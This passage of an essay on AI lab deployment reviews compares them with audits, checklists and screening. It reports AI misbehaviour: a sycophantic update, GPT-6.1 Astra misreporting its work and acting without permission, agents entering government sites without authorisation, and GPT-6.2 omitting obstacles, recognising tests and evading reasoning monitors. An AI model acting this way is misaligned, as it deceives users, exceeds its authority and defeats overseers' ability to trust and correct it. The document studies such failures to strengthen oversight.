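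The plan's weakness was that an ambiguous result isn't alarming until someone has had time to look into it, and the team had to warn the new Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The employees who complained expected the model to pass anyway, so a longer review might well have reached the same decision. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

### An update that felt "slightly off"

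A year later, OpenAI reviewed an update to the same model, and this time some reviewers gave a warning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened to that warning.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

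Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- Its offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

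The experts did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related issues, but the launch review had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. The review therefore had no score or rule for what worried the experts.

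OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a vague impression, and it decided to launch, which it now says was "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up ratings, and training on those ratings had probably helped cause the problem. In an invented example, users rate 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them about personal decisions, and the old version gets a thumbs-up on 80% of each kind. The update improves ordinary answers slightly, raising their approval to 82%. It also agrees with whatever people say about their personal decisions, which raises approval of those answers to 90%.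 Overall approval rises to 82.8%, and more than a third of the gain comes from the harmful answers. Testing more users would make OpenAI more confident in the update without revealing the harm.

The experts' unease about the update turned out to be justified, but testers may often feel that something is slightly off, and OpenAI does not say how many harmless updates had drawn the same remark. Suppose 10% of updates are bad, and experts express unease about 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. After such a remark, the chance that the update is bad is only 25%. That would be a weak reason to abandon an update, but it would justify another week of testing if a bad launch does more than four times as much harm as a week's delay. OpenAI describes its choice as one between launching and withholding the update, but it could also have held the update for a few days to find out what was bothering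 the testers.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to the review, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice. Most importantly, it promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B test looked good.

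That last promise gives expert testers a standing they lacked in April 2025. But it doesn't define how strong their doubts have to be or who has to be persuaded, so a team that wants to launch can still decide that a doubt is too slight to count.

### A day's review before staff could use a model

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review that Claude Mythos Preview had to go through before the company's own staff began using it widely. Reviewing a model this early was an advance, since models can do damage before any customer sees them. Staff were using the model by 24 February, so the review evidently didn't delay it for long.

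Reviewers can run many automated tests in a day, but they may still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one out of every 10,000 tasks, and reviewers can run and examine 2,000 tasks in 24 hours. They have about an 18% chance of seeing it once or more. If staff then give the model 5,000 tasks a day, it will do the same thing about 21 times in the 42 days between the start of internal use and Anthropic's public analysis of the model's alignment risks. The failure rate and task counts are invented, but any lab whose staff use a model heavily will soon give it far more tasks than a one-day review could.

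A short review is therefore easiest to defend when good monitoring follows it. Anthropic later admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Errors in evaluation can mislead reviewers, and errors in monitoring make it less likely that anyone will notice the problem later. Reviewers with 24 hours have little chance to check whether their colleagues ran the tests properly, so they mostly have to trust the results. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting errors that outsiders could hardly have discovered, but the admission also means that the tests and monitoring behind the review were weaker than the reviewers may have thought.

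### The pressure to find nothing

Staff began using Mythos Preview on the same day that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy ended the company's commitment to pause. Until then, reviewers had been under the pressure Karnofsky described to find that a model lacked a dangerous capability, and more time would not have removed that pressure.

The consequences of declaring a threshold crossed can change a review's result even when the reviewers are honest. Suppose that after all the tests, reviewers think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Wrongly clearing it would do 10 units of harm, so clearing it has an expected harm of 3 units. If declaring the threshold crossed only means adding some monitoring, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm from a false alarm is then 0.7 units (a 70% chance of 1 unit), and the reviewers should declare the threshold crossed. If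 it means a pause that does 10 units of harm, the expected harm from a false alarm is 7 units, and they should clear the model. The evidence about the model is the same in both cases, so the finding about what it can do depends partly on how much the response would hurt the company.

Karnofsky's belief that Anthropic's decisions stayed reasonable deserves weight, because he was in a far better position to know than outside critics. But he helped design the policy, which gives him some reason to think well of how people applied it.

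He could be right about every decision, and the pressure could still have mattered. A lab might face ten close calls, each of which a careful person under no pressure would be equally likely to decide either way. If all ten are decided as "no dangerous capability", an auditor who examines them one at a time will find ten reasonable decisions. But without some common influence, the chance of all ten favouring the company is about one in a thousand. The influence might be innocent, such as a test that understates every model's ability. To find out, an auditor would need a list of all the close calls and how each was decided.

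### The release OpenAI cancelled

The best evidence that an internal review can stop a launch comes from September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but on 28 September the company announced that it would not release it.

OpenAI scrapped the release of a model after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI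 delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay rather than a cancellation. But OpenAI told Zeff's newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, that it would work on the safety of future models instead, and the next Astra it released had a different number.

This refusal was easier than the one OpenAI failed to make in April 2025, partly because the problems showed up in test results and not only as a feeling that something was off. OpenAI had also recently measured the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with what it called a new suite of alignment evaluations. One new test checked whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in public products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. With a recent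 baseline like this, reviewers can object that a new model deceives or overreaches more than the last one, without having to settle how much is acceptable.

It also helped that customers could go on using the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But that can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had a fallback for GPT-4o in 2024, and the speed of the rollback in 2025 shows that it had one then too.

| | What the tests showed before the decision | Fallback | Decision |
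|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Nothing that stopped the launch | An earlier version, already tested | Launch |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores, but some experts uneasy | The version already in use | Launch, then withdraw |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and unapproved action than its predecessor | GPT-6 Astra | Cancel |

The other large difference was public attention. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test that summer. In August the company paused some of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting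 into government websites without authorisation. A few days later, it would have been awkward to launch a model that was more inclined to act without permission.

The timing also gave OpenAI a reason to publicise the decision. Beaumont notes that it came a day before AI executives, including OpenAI's president, were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and that Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down. The timing doesn't make the researchers' concerns any less real, but OpenAI made the review's hardest decision when refusing to launch was unusually easy to explain and launching was unusually risky for its reputation. The same decision in a quieter year would be a harder test of the review.

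In 2025 OpenAI promised to let deception block a launch, and in 2026 it cancelled a launch partly because of deception, as one would expect if the promise had changed the review. But the new tests, the incidents and the public pressure also came before the decision, and a single case can't show which of them were necessary for it.

### How much can one refusal show?

OpenAI gave up a more capable model days or weeks before launch, which it would hardly have done if its review were meant only to reassure outsiders. This is strong evidence that the people who test its models can change what the company does, at least in some conditions.

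OpenAI's refusal to release the model is much weaker evidence about how often reviews change decisions. An outsider would need to know how many other models had shown similar regressions and what happened to them, and a lab has more reason to announce a refusal than to admit that it overlooked a bad result. The refusal also does not establish how dangerous this model was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, says OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but that people could not tell from the information released how likely it was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomes the decision, but argues that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

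Barez also pointed out that a company that cancels a model can train the next one to do better on the tests that exposed the problem without fixing its cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement would hold outside those tests.

### What happened to the next Astra

OpenAI kept releasing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an update to two other models on 7 October, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Both documents include sections on whether the model deceives users and respects warnings. The next Astra, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November. The cancellation therefore left a gap of two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1. OpenAI couldn't have been sure in September that the gap would be so short.

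Testing of GPT-6.2 changed the model before launch in at least one respect. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. It had tested an early version with the separate biological classifiers turned off, to see whether the model would refuse dangerous requests by itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that this version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Every version with the full public safeguards had also refused them, so users would probably have had some protection anyway. Still, the finding came 18 days before the release, early enough for OpenAI to act on it and for SecureBio to test the result, whereas GPT-4o's testers in 2024 had a week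 in total.

The results on honesty are less reassuring. In the system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1, which wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

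OpenAI may have applied the same standard both times. GPT-6.1 could have been much more deceptive than GPT-6.2, and it had also got worse at staying within its authority, whereas GPT-6.2 appears to have roughly held steady on most tests of that kind. Or, after seven weeks without a new flagship, OpenAI may have accepted in November something close to what it had refused in September. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without GPT-6.1's and GPT-6.2's scores on the same tests. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a press report that GPT-6.2 was twice as likely to conceal that its coding had failed in OpenAI's tests. That could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, and only the second would obviously call for another cancellation.

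The scores may also be less informative than they were in September. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, so an unchanged score could hide a decline. Mowshowitz, who had already thought GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", argues much the same. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he finds that the released model often goes beyond what its user wanted and that most of the feedback on it has been negative. His judgement is partly subjective, but it comes from use outside OpenAI's tests, where Barez said the evidence should come from.

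GPT-6.2 also becomes the predecessor of the next model OpenAI reviews. If reviewers ask only whether a new model is worse than the last one, a model that omits obstacles as often as GPT-6.2 will pass without anyone deciding that the omissions are acceptable. NASA's engineers came to accept eroded O-rings in a similar way, one flight at a time. Also comparing each new model with GPT-6 Astra would at least keep the change visible.

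## Which ways of keeping reviewers honest and attentive have been tested?

A single case like OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 can't show which features of a review make it work. Researchers in other fields have learned more by changing how inspectors worked in some places and not in others, or by repeating the inspectors' work to check their findings. Few of them studied internal review itself, so their results apply only in part.

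### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors had to visit three times a year, measure what came out of the plant's chimneys and drains, and report the results to the state regulator, which could close the plant or cut off its electricity.

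The formal rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to act on, and plant owners went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator didn't act on them.

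Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit. About half stayed on the old system. For the others, chosen at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
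- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants on the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. For soot and dust, those auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The repeat readings put 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no need to protect a clean plant, but writing down a figure just under the limit costs less than measuring the real one, so the old system produced box-ticking as well as cover-ups.

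Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants on the new one, so the difference can't be due to better firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants on the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because they put less into the water. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports probably led these plants to clean up because the regulator was likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off power over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was up to one and a half times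 over.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction because a few extremely dirty plants on the old system contribute a lot to it. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

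Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015, using software that assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can control the assignments. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' own research network, J-PAL, describes the larger scheme but gives no results for it. Two years is also too short to learn whether the auditors and the people who recheck them would eventually collude.

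### Which of the four changes worked?

Each plant got either all four changes or none, so the trial measured only their combined effect. The fall in false reports could have come entirely from random assignment, entirely from the repeat readings, or from all four changes together, with none having any effect without the others. An organisation that copied only the random assignment would get the full benefit in the first case and none in the other two.

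Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. Without supervision, a better-paid auditor could keep inventing figures. With repeat readings alone, auditors would still need to please the plants that hired them. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old prices, their fees wouldn't have covered the cost of an honest audit. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of only about 30 plants each, and the researchers judged their sample too small even to test each change separately.

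Reported pollution at plants on the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just as accuracy began to affect auditors' fees, which suggests that pay may have had an effect. But the researchers had also applied the pay formula to the first year's readings to show each auditor how it worked, so some of the jump may have come from auditors learning how they had scored. An organisation could give reviewers their scores without paying bonuses.

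*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a laboratory experiment, separated the effects of who chooses the auditor and who pays, which Gujarat had changed together. People playing auditors were more lenient when the company under inspection had both chosen and paid them, especially when the evidence against it looked bad. When the company paid them but had not chosen them, they were no more lenient than usual. The chosen auditors didn't think better of the company's conduct, so they seem to have read the evidence correctly and then returned a favour, which more training in reading evidence would not have prevented. A laboratory game can't reproduce the prospect of years of further business, so payment may matter more in a real market.

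Of the reviews described earlier, ethics review is most like the old Gujarat system when a sponsor shops for a board, because the sponsor chooses and pays the reviewer. Reviewers inside a company get their salaries whatever they find, but a team may still be able to pick a friendly colleague to approve its work. The repeat readings are harder to copy, because two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a product is too risky, while two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Paying reviewers to agree with a second opinion could teach them to guess what the second reviewer will say.

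### Who should inspect a factory?

In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) recount this case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* and ask what makes such auditors report more or fewer problems. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers by one large auditing firm, which found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

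| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Seven more training courses for the best-trained member | About one more violation |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though the increase got smaller with each extra year of experience. Teams reported slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

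The auditing firm assigned staff mainly by language and availability, and Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so these differences probably don't just reflect which teams went to the worst factories. But nobody repeated the inspections, so the study, unlike the Gujarat trial, can't show whether a team reported more violations because it noticed more or because it was stricter about minor problems.

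Rotating auditors has a small effect, about a third of a violation per audit. Gujarat's old system limited how long a firm could keep auditing the same plant, but false reports were still common. Rotation may matter more where reviewers and teams become close, but it discards what a reviewer has learned about the work, and a specialised field may have few people to rotate. Training doesn't have these drawbacks, and it was associated with more reported violations even after allowing for age and experience.

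The form that reviewers fill in can also affect what they notice. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment in which audit staff whose forms already showed last year's risk ratings were worse at spotting risks that had changed. One proposed reason is that staff took the old rating as one their firm would accept if they were unsure. Many internal reviews risk the same mistake by letting a team start from its last approved submission. Starting from a blank form takes longer, so an organisation might leave only the risk ratings blank and prefill the rest.

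### Surgical checklists on paper and in the operating theatre

Surgery is an unusually good place to compare the record of a check with the check itself. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include whether they have the right patient, whether antibiotics were given on time and whether any sponge is missing.

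*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world adopted a checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Many hospitals and governments adopted checklists, and Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) then compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with a similar number afterwards, and found no significant improvement.

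| Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, all eight | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Their four in high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Their four in poorer countries | 2.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Even in the first study, the fall in deaths at the richer hospitals was small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's result is also compatible with a worthwhile reduction in the odds of death, of up to about a fifth, but not with a halving. Having less room to improve is a weaker explanation for the difference in complications, which fell by almost a third at the richer hospitals in the first study and barely changed in Ontario. But the Ontario figures came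 from administrative records, which probably miss many complications.

Some of the improvement in the first study may also have come from things other than the checklist. The study had no comparison hospitals, so it couldn't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes over the same months. Each hospital had a local leader for the project and support from its managers. Haynes and colleagues told the local investigators where their hospital's care was deficient, and helped to train the staff. The hospitals might have improved with this attention even without the checklist. The presence of an observer in the operating room doesn't explain the result, which held when the researchers allowed for it.

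A third possibility is that Ontario's staff completed the forms more often than the checks. Even in the first study, with all its support, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. A hospital that adopts a checklist because it has to publish a figure could easily do worse.

Observers have found surgical teams completing less of the safety checklist than hospitals reported or recorded. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained staff to watch 854 operations at ten hospitals and found that teams often did not follow the checklist fully. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* used video of 45 gynaecological operations in a single operating room. According to the patients' electronic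 records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed 47%. The teams held the first two of the checklist's three pauses in every operation but left out much of what the pauses were meant to cover.

The video may miss some checks, because staff can check a label without saying so. Even so, a hospital with only its own records would not know that the two figures differed. Neither study took place in Ontario, so they make box-ticking there plausible but don't prove it.

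Internal reviews can be measured in the same way as surgical checklists, although a checklist isn't an internal review because the surgical team checks its own work. An organisation can sit in on or record a sample of its reviews and count how many of the required questions anyone discussed. Lidz and colleagues did this with ethics boards and found similar gaps.

### Planted threats in baggage screening

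Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and tells the screener the result. This gives managers a detection rate. It also means screeners see threats more often, which ought to reduce the tendency to miss rare targets.

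Threat image projection, which shows baggage screeners planted pictures of threats, is widely used, but the evidence that it keeps them attentive at real checkpoints is limited. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) says that the images increase screeners' attention and motivation, but the study was designed to test whether the images look real. A laboratory version of the method did reduce misses. Real bombs in baggage are so rare that it is nearly impossible to measure directly whether planted pictures help screeners find more of them.

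Test images planted in baggage X-rays need to look real, because screeners may learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some inserted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. If 40% of the planted images have a visible flaw and a screener catches all of those, but only 70% of the convincing ones, the airport will record a detection rate of 82% when the screener's real rate is 70%. Practice at spotting flaws will widen the gap. Reviewers at a company or on an ethics board could likewise spot a fake proposal if it came from a team that nobody had heard of.

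Internal reviews also have far fewer cases than airports do. A reviewer who catches 7 out of 10 planted faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. An airport can easily run 100 tests per screener because each takes seconds. A convincing fake submission may take days to write and hours to review, while real projects wait. Most organisations could therefore use seeded tests to assess a whole review process over a year or two, but not to rank individual reviewers. Planting a single fault in a genuine submission, with the team's agreement, would take less work than inventing a whole project, but someone would have to remove the fault before the work goes ahead.

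The tests could also damage trust. Coast IRB objected to GAO's undercover test, though it was hardly neutral, having just failed publicly. Airport screeners know that planted images will appear and get immediate feedback, so they have less reason to see the tests as a trap. Reviewers who expect tests may look harder at everything, or they may waste time hunting for fakes.

The European Union also lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, says little is known about how performance changes over a session. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, cites a study of airport screeners whose performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Reading a risk assessment is more varied and takes more thought,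 so the 20-minute limit does not carry over to it. But ethics boards have also had long sessions with heavy workloads.

### Review in teams of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of one project manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models.

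In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. Teams tended to put saving money ahead of catching cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by teams had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less.

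Requiring a reviewer's approval for each part of the program did not reliably close the gap. Results were similar whether separate agents reviewed the code, the coders reviewed each other or the manager reviewed everyone. Instructions to consider the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, though unevenly across the models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of the system's safety requirements, which the manager shared with every coder.

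Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each group member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task. They explained much less in a second task, a news recommender. The lead and the document together were still the most reliable remedy in that task.

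These results are weak evidence about people. The agents in a team were copies of one model, so a reviewer probably shared the blind spots of the agent it reviewed. The agents also had no careers to protect or colleagues to offend, so some of the main reasons human reviewers hold back didn't apply. This experiment doesn't refute DORA's case for peer review, which rests on surveys of human programmers.

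The safety lead also differed from an internal reviewer because it belonged to the team and could fix faults itself. A third task, writing consulting proposals, came closer to internal review. The researchers put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation and gave it explicit authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on this task, the team's proposals then scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. Another Claude model did the scoring, so the result depends on how well one model can judge another's ethics.

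## How should a frontier lab design its deployment review?

Nobody appears to have tested one design of deployment review against another at an AI lab. A lab therefore has to build its review from features that worked elsewhere, or whose absence let something go wrong. In the table, "trial" marks features supported by a randomised trial or controlled experiment in another field, "comparison" marks those supported by comparing organisations or periods without random assignment, and "cases" marks those supported by incidents and reasoning.

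| Feature | Failure it answers | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on changes and access | Risky work escapes under a harmless label | Cases | Many harmless changes need a quick check |
| Technical gate | Someone launches without review | Cases | Engineering work, and delay to urgent fixes |
| Depth scaled to risk, with safe defaults | Reviewers skim because everything reaches them | Comparison | A wrong rating gives dangerous work a light check |
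| Early review | Reviewers find faults too late to fix them | Cases | Time spent on models that never launch |
| Minimum testing time | Unclear results go unexamined | Cases | Later launches |
| Reviewers who don't depend on the launch | Reviewers please the team | Trial, of outside auditors | Reviewers may know less about the model |
| Written reasons for overrides | Executives reject advice without explaining why | Cases | A little of the executives' time |
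| Exceptions that expire | Temporary permissions become permanent | Cases | Renewal work |
| Independent reading of unclear rules | The team picks the reading that suits it | Cases | A wait for an answer |
| Seeded tests | Nobody knows what reviewers miss | Trial, of visual search | Staff time and some trust |
| Protected reporting | Skipped reviews stay hidden | Cases | Investigating mistaken reports |
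| Outside audit | The lab marks its own work | Trial, of pollution readings | Money, and access to secrets |

The evidence for most of these features comes only from individual cases, so nobody can say how much they would help. Several are easy enough to be worth adopting anyway.

### What should start a review, and how deep should it go?

A lab can require a review whenever anything changes that could alter what the model does, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training), system prompt, tools, safeguards or computing power per answer, or whenever people who couldn't use the model before gain access to it. The requirement applies whatever the team calls the work. This rule would have covered the change to Grok's prompt, the Deep Think update and the coding model that xAI considered exempt from its limit on dishonesty.

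The trigger should also depend on an event that nobody has to judge. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model runs from when the company judges it to be riskier. The day staff first used the model would be a firmer starting point, because access logs record it. Another Anthropic rule comes closer to this, as it requires the company's regular Risk Reports to cover any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

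A trigger this broad would overwhelm reviewers unless most changes got only a quick check. A small correction to a prompt could pass automatic tests, go to 1% of users first, and be rolled back automatically if something went wrong. A new tool or a jump in test scores would go to a reviewer, and a model that might have crossed a dangerous threshold would get the full review. Safe defaults make the quick check less risky. If every update runs behind the same classifiers unless someone grants an exception, reviewers don't have to check each time that the classifiers are on.

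Software can set the first rating based on what has changed, but only a reviewer should be able to lower it. The rating should not depend on how well earlier updates went, because relying on that was the flaw in the Rogers algorithm. Reviewers should also fully review a small random sample of quick-route changes to find out what the quick route misses. The evidence for scaling the depth of review comes mainly from Google's figures on Android and from the better record of British financial firms that made smaller releases, though neither comparison rules out other causes.

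### A gate that recognises the exact version

Software can compute a short code from a model's files and settings, and this code changes whenever anyone alters them. The lab's servers would run only versions whose codes reviewers had signed. xAI's promise to stop employees from changing prompts without review amounts to a check of this kind, and a frontier lab should extend it to the tools its own staff use.

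Engineers should always be able to restore a previously approved version without another review. OpenAI had to restore one in April 2025, and a second review would only have prolonged the harm. New emergency fixes need a fast route, with one reviewer on call and a full review afterwards. DORA recommends making the normal process quick and reliable enough to handle emergencies too, which would give teams less reason to call something an emergency.

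A gate can't control a copy of the model on another company's servers, so OpenAI would have needed a way to enforce the joint review on Microsoft before handing over GPT-4. A gate also can't detect whether the reviewer who signed had read anything. The remaining features matter more once a gate is in place, because teams that can't skip a review have more reason to turn it into box-ticking.

### Enough time, and early enough

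Reviewers should see the plan before training starts, agree on the tests and write down which results would stop the launch. They can then ask for different training data or another safeguard while changes are still easy to make. By this standard, even SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2, 18 days before release, came late. Early review takes time, however, and reviewers who helped to shape a model may find it harder to reject.

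A lab should decide how long testing lasts based on what the tests need to detect. Suppose the current model hides a failure from its user in 2% of coding tasks, and reviewers want an 80% chance of noticing if an update doubles that rate. They need about 1,140 transcripts from the new model and as many on file from the old one. At ten minutes each, reading the new ones takes 190 hours, or about a week for five reviewers. In two days they could read only 480, and the rate would have to rise to nearly 5% for them to have the same chance of noticing. The testing period should start when reviewers receive the version the lab intends to release, and restart if the team changes that version substantially.

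Direct evidence on testing time is limited. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster testing and that the testing took place without appropriate security checks. According to the same report, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Frequent deadlines can also do harm; Anthropic found that its three-month testing interval led to rushed tests. A minimum time for each review therefore helps only if the lab also limits how many reviews its testers do at once.

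### Who reviews, and who says what the rules mean?

Reviewers shouldn't receive bonuses for launches, and nobody responsible for the product should decide their promotions. The head of review could report to a board committee, which would have to approve that person's dismissal. When several reviewers have the right expertise, the head should assign one at random so that the product team can't choose a friend.

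The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for making reviewers independent, although it tested independence together with three other changes, and its auditors came from outside firms. A lab's employees depend on it for their salaries even when their bonuses don't depend on the launch, and if they own shares, they also gain when a launch succeeds. A lab can reduce this dependence but can't remove it, which is one reason to bring in outside reviewers as well.

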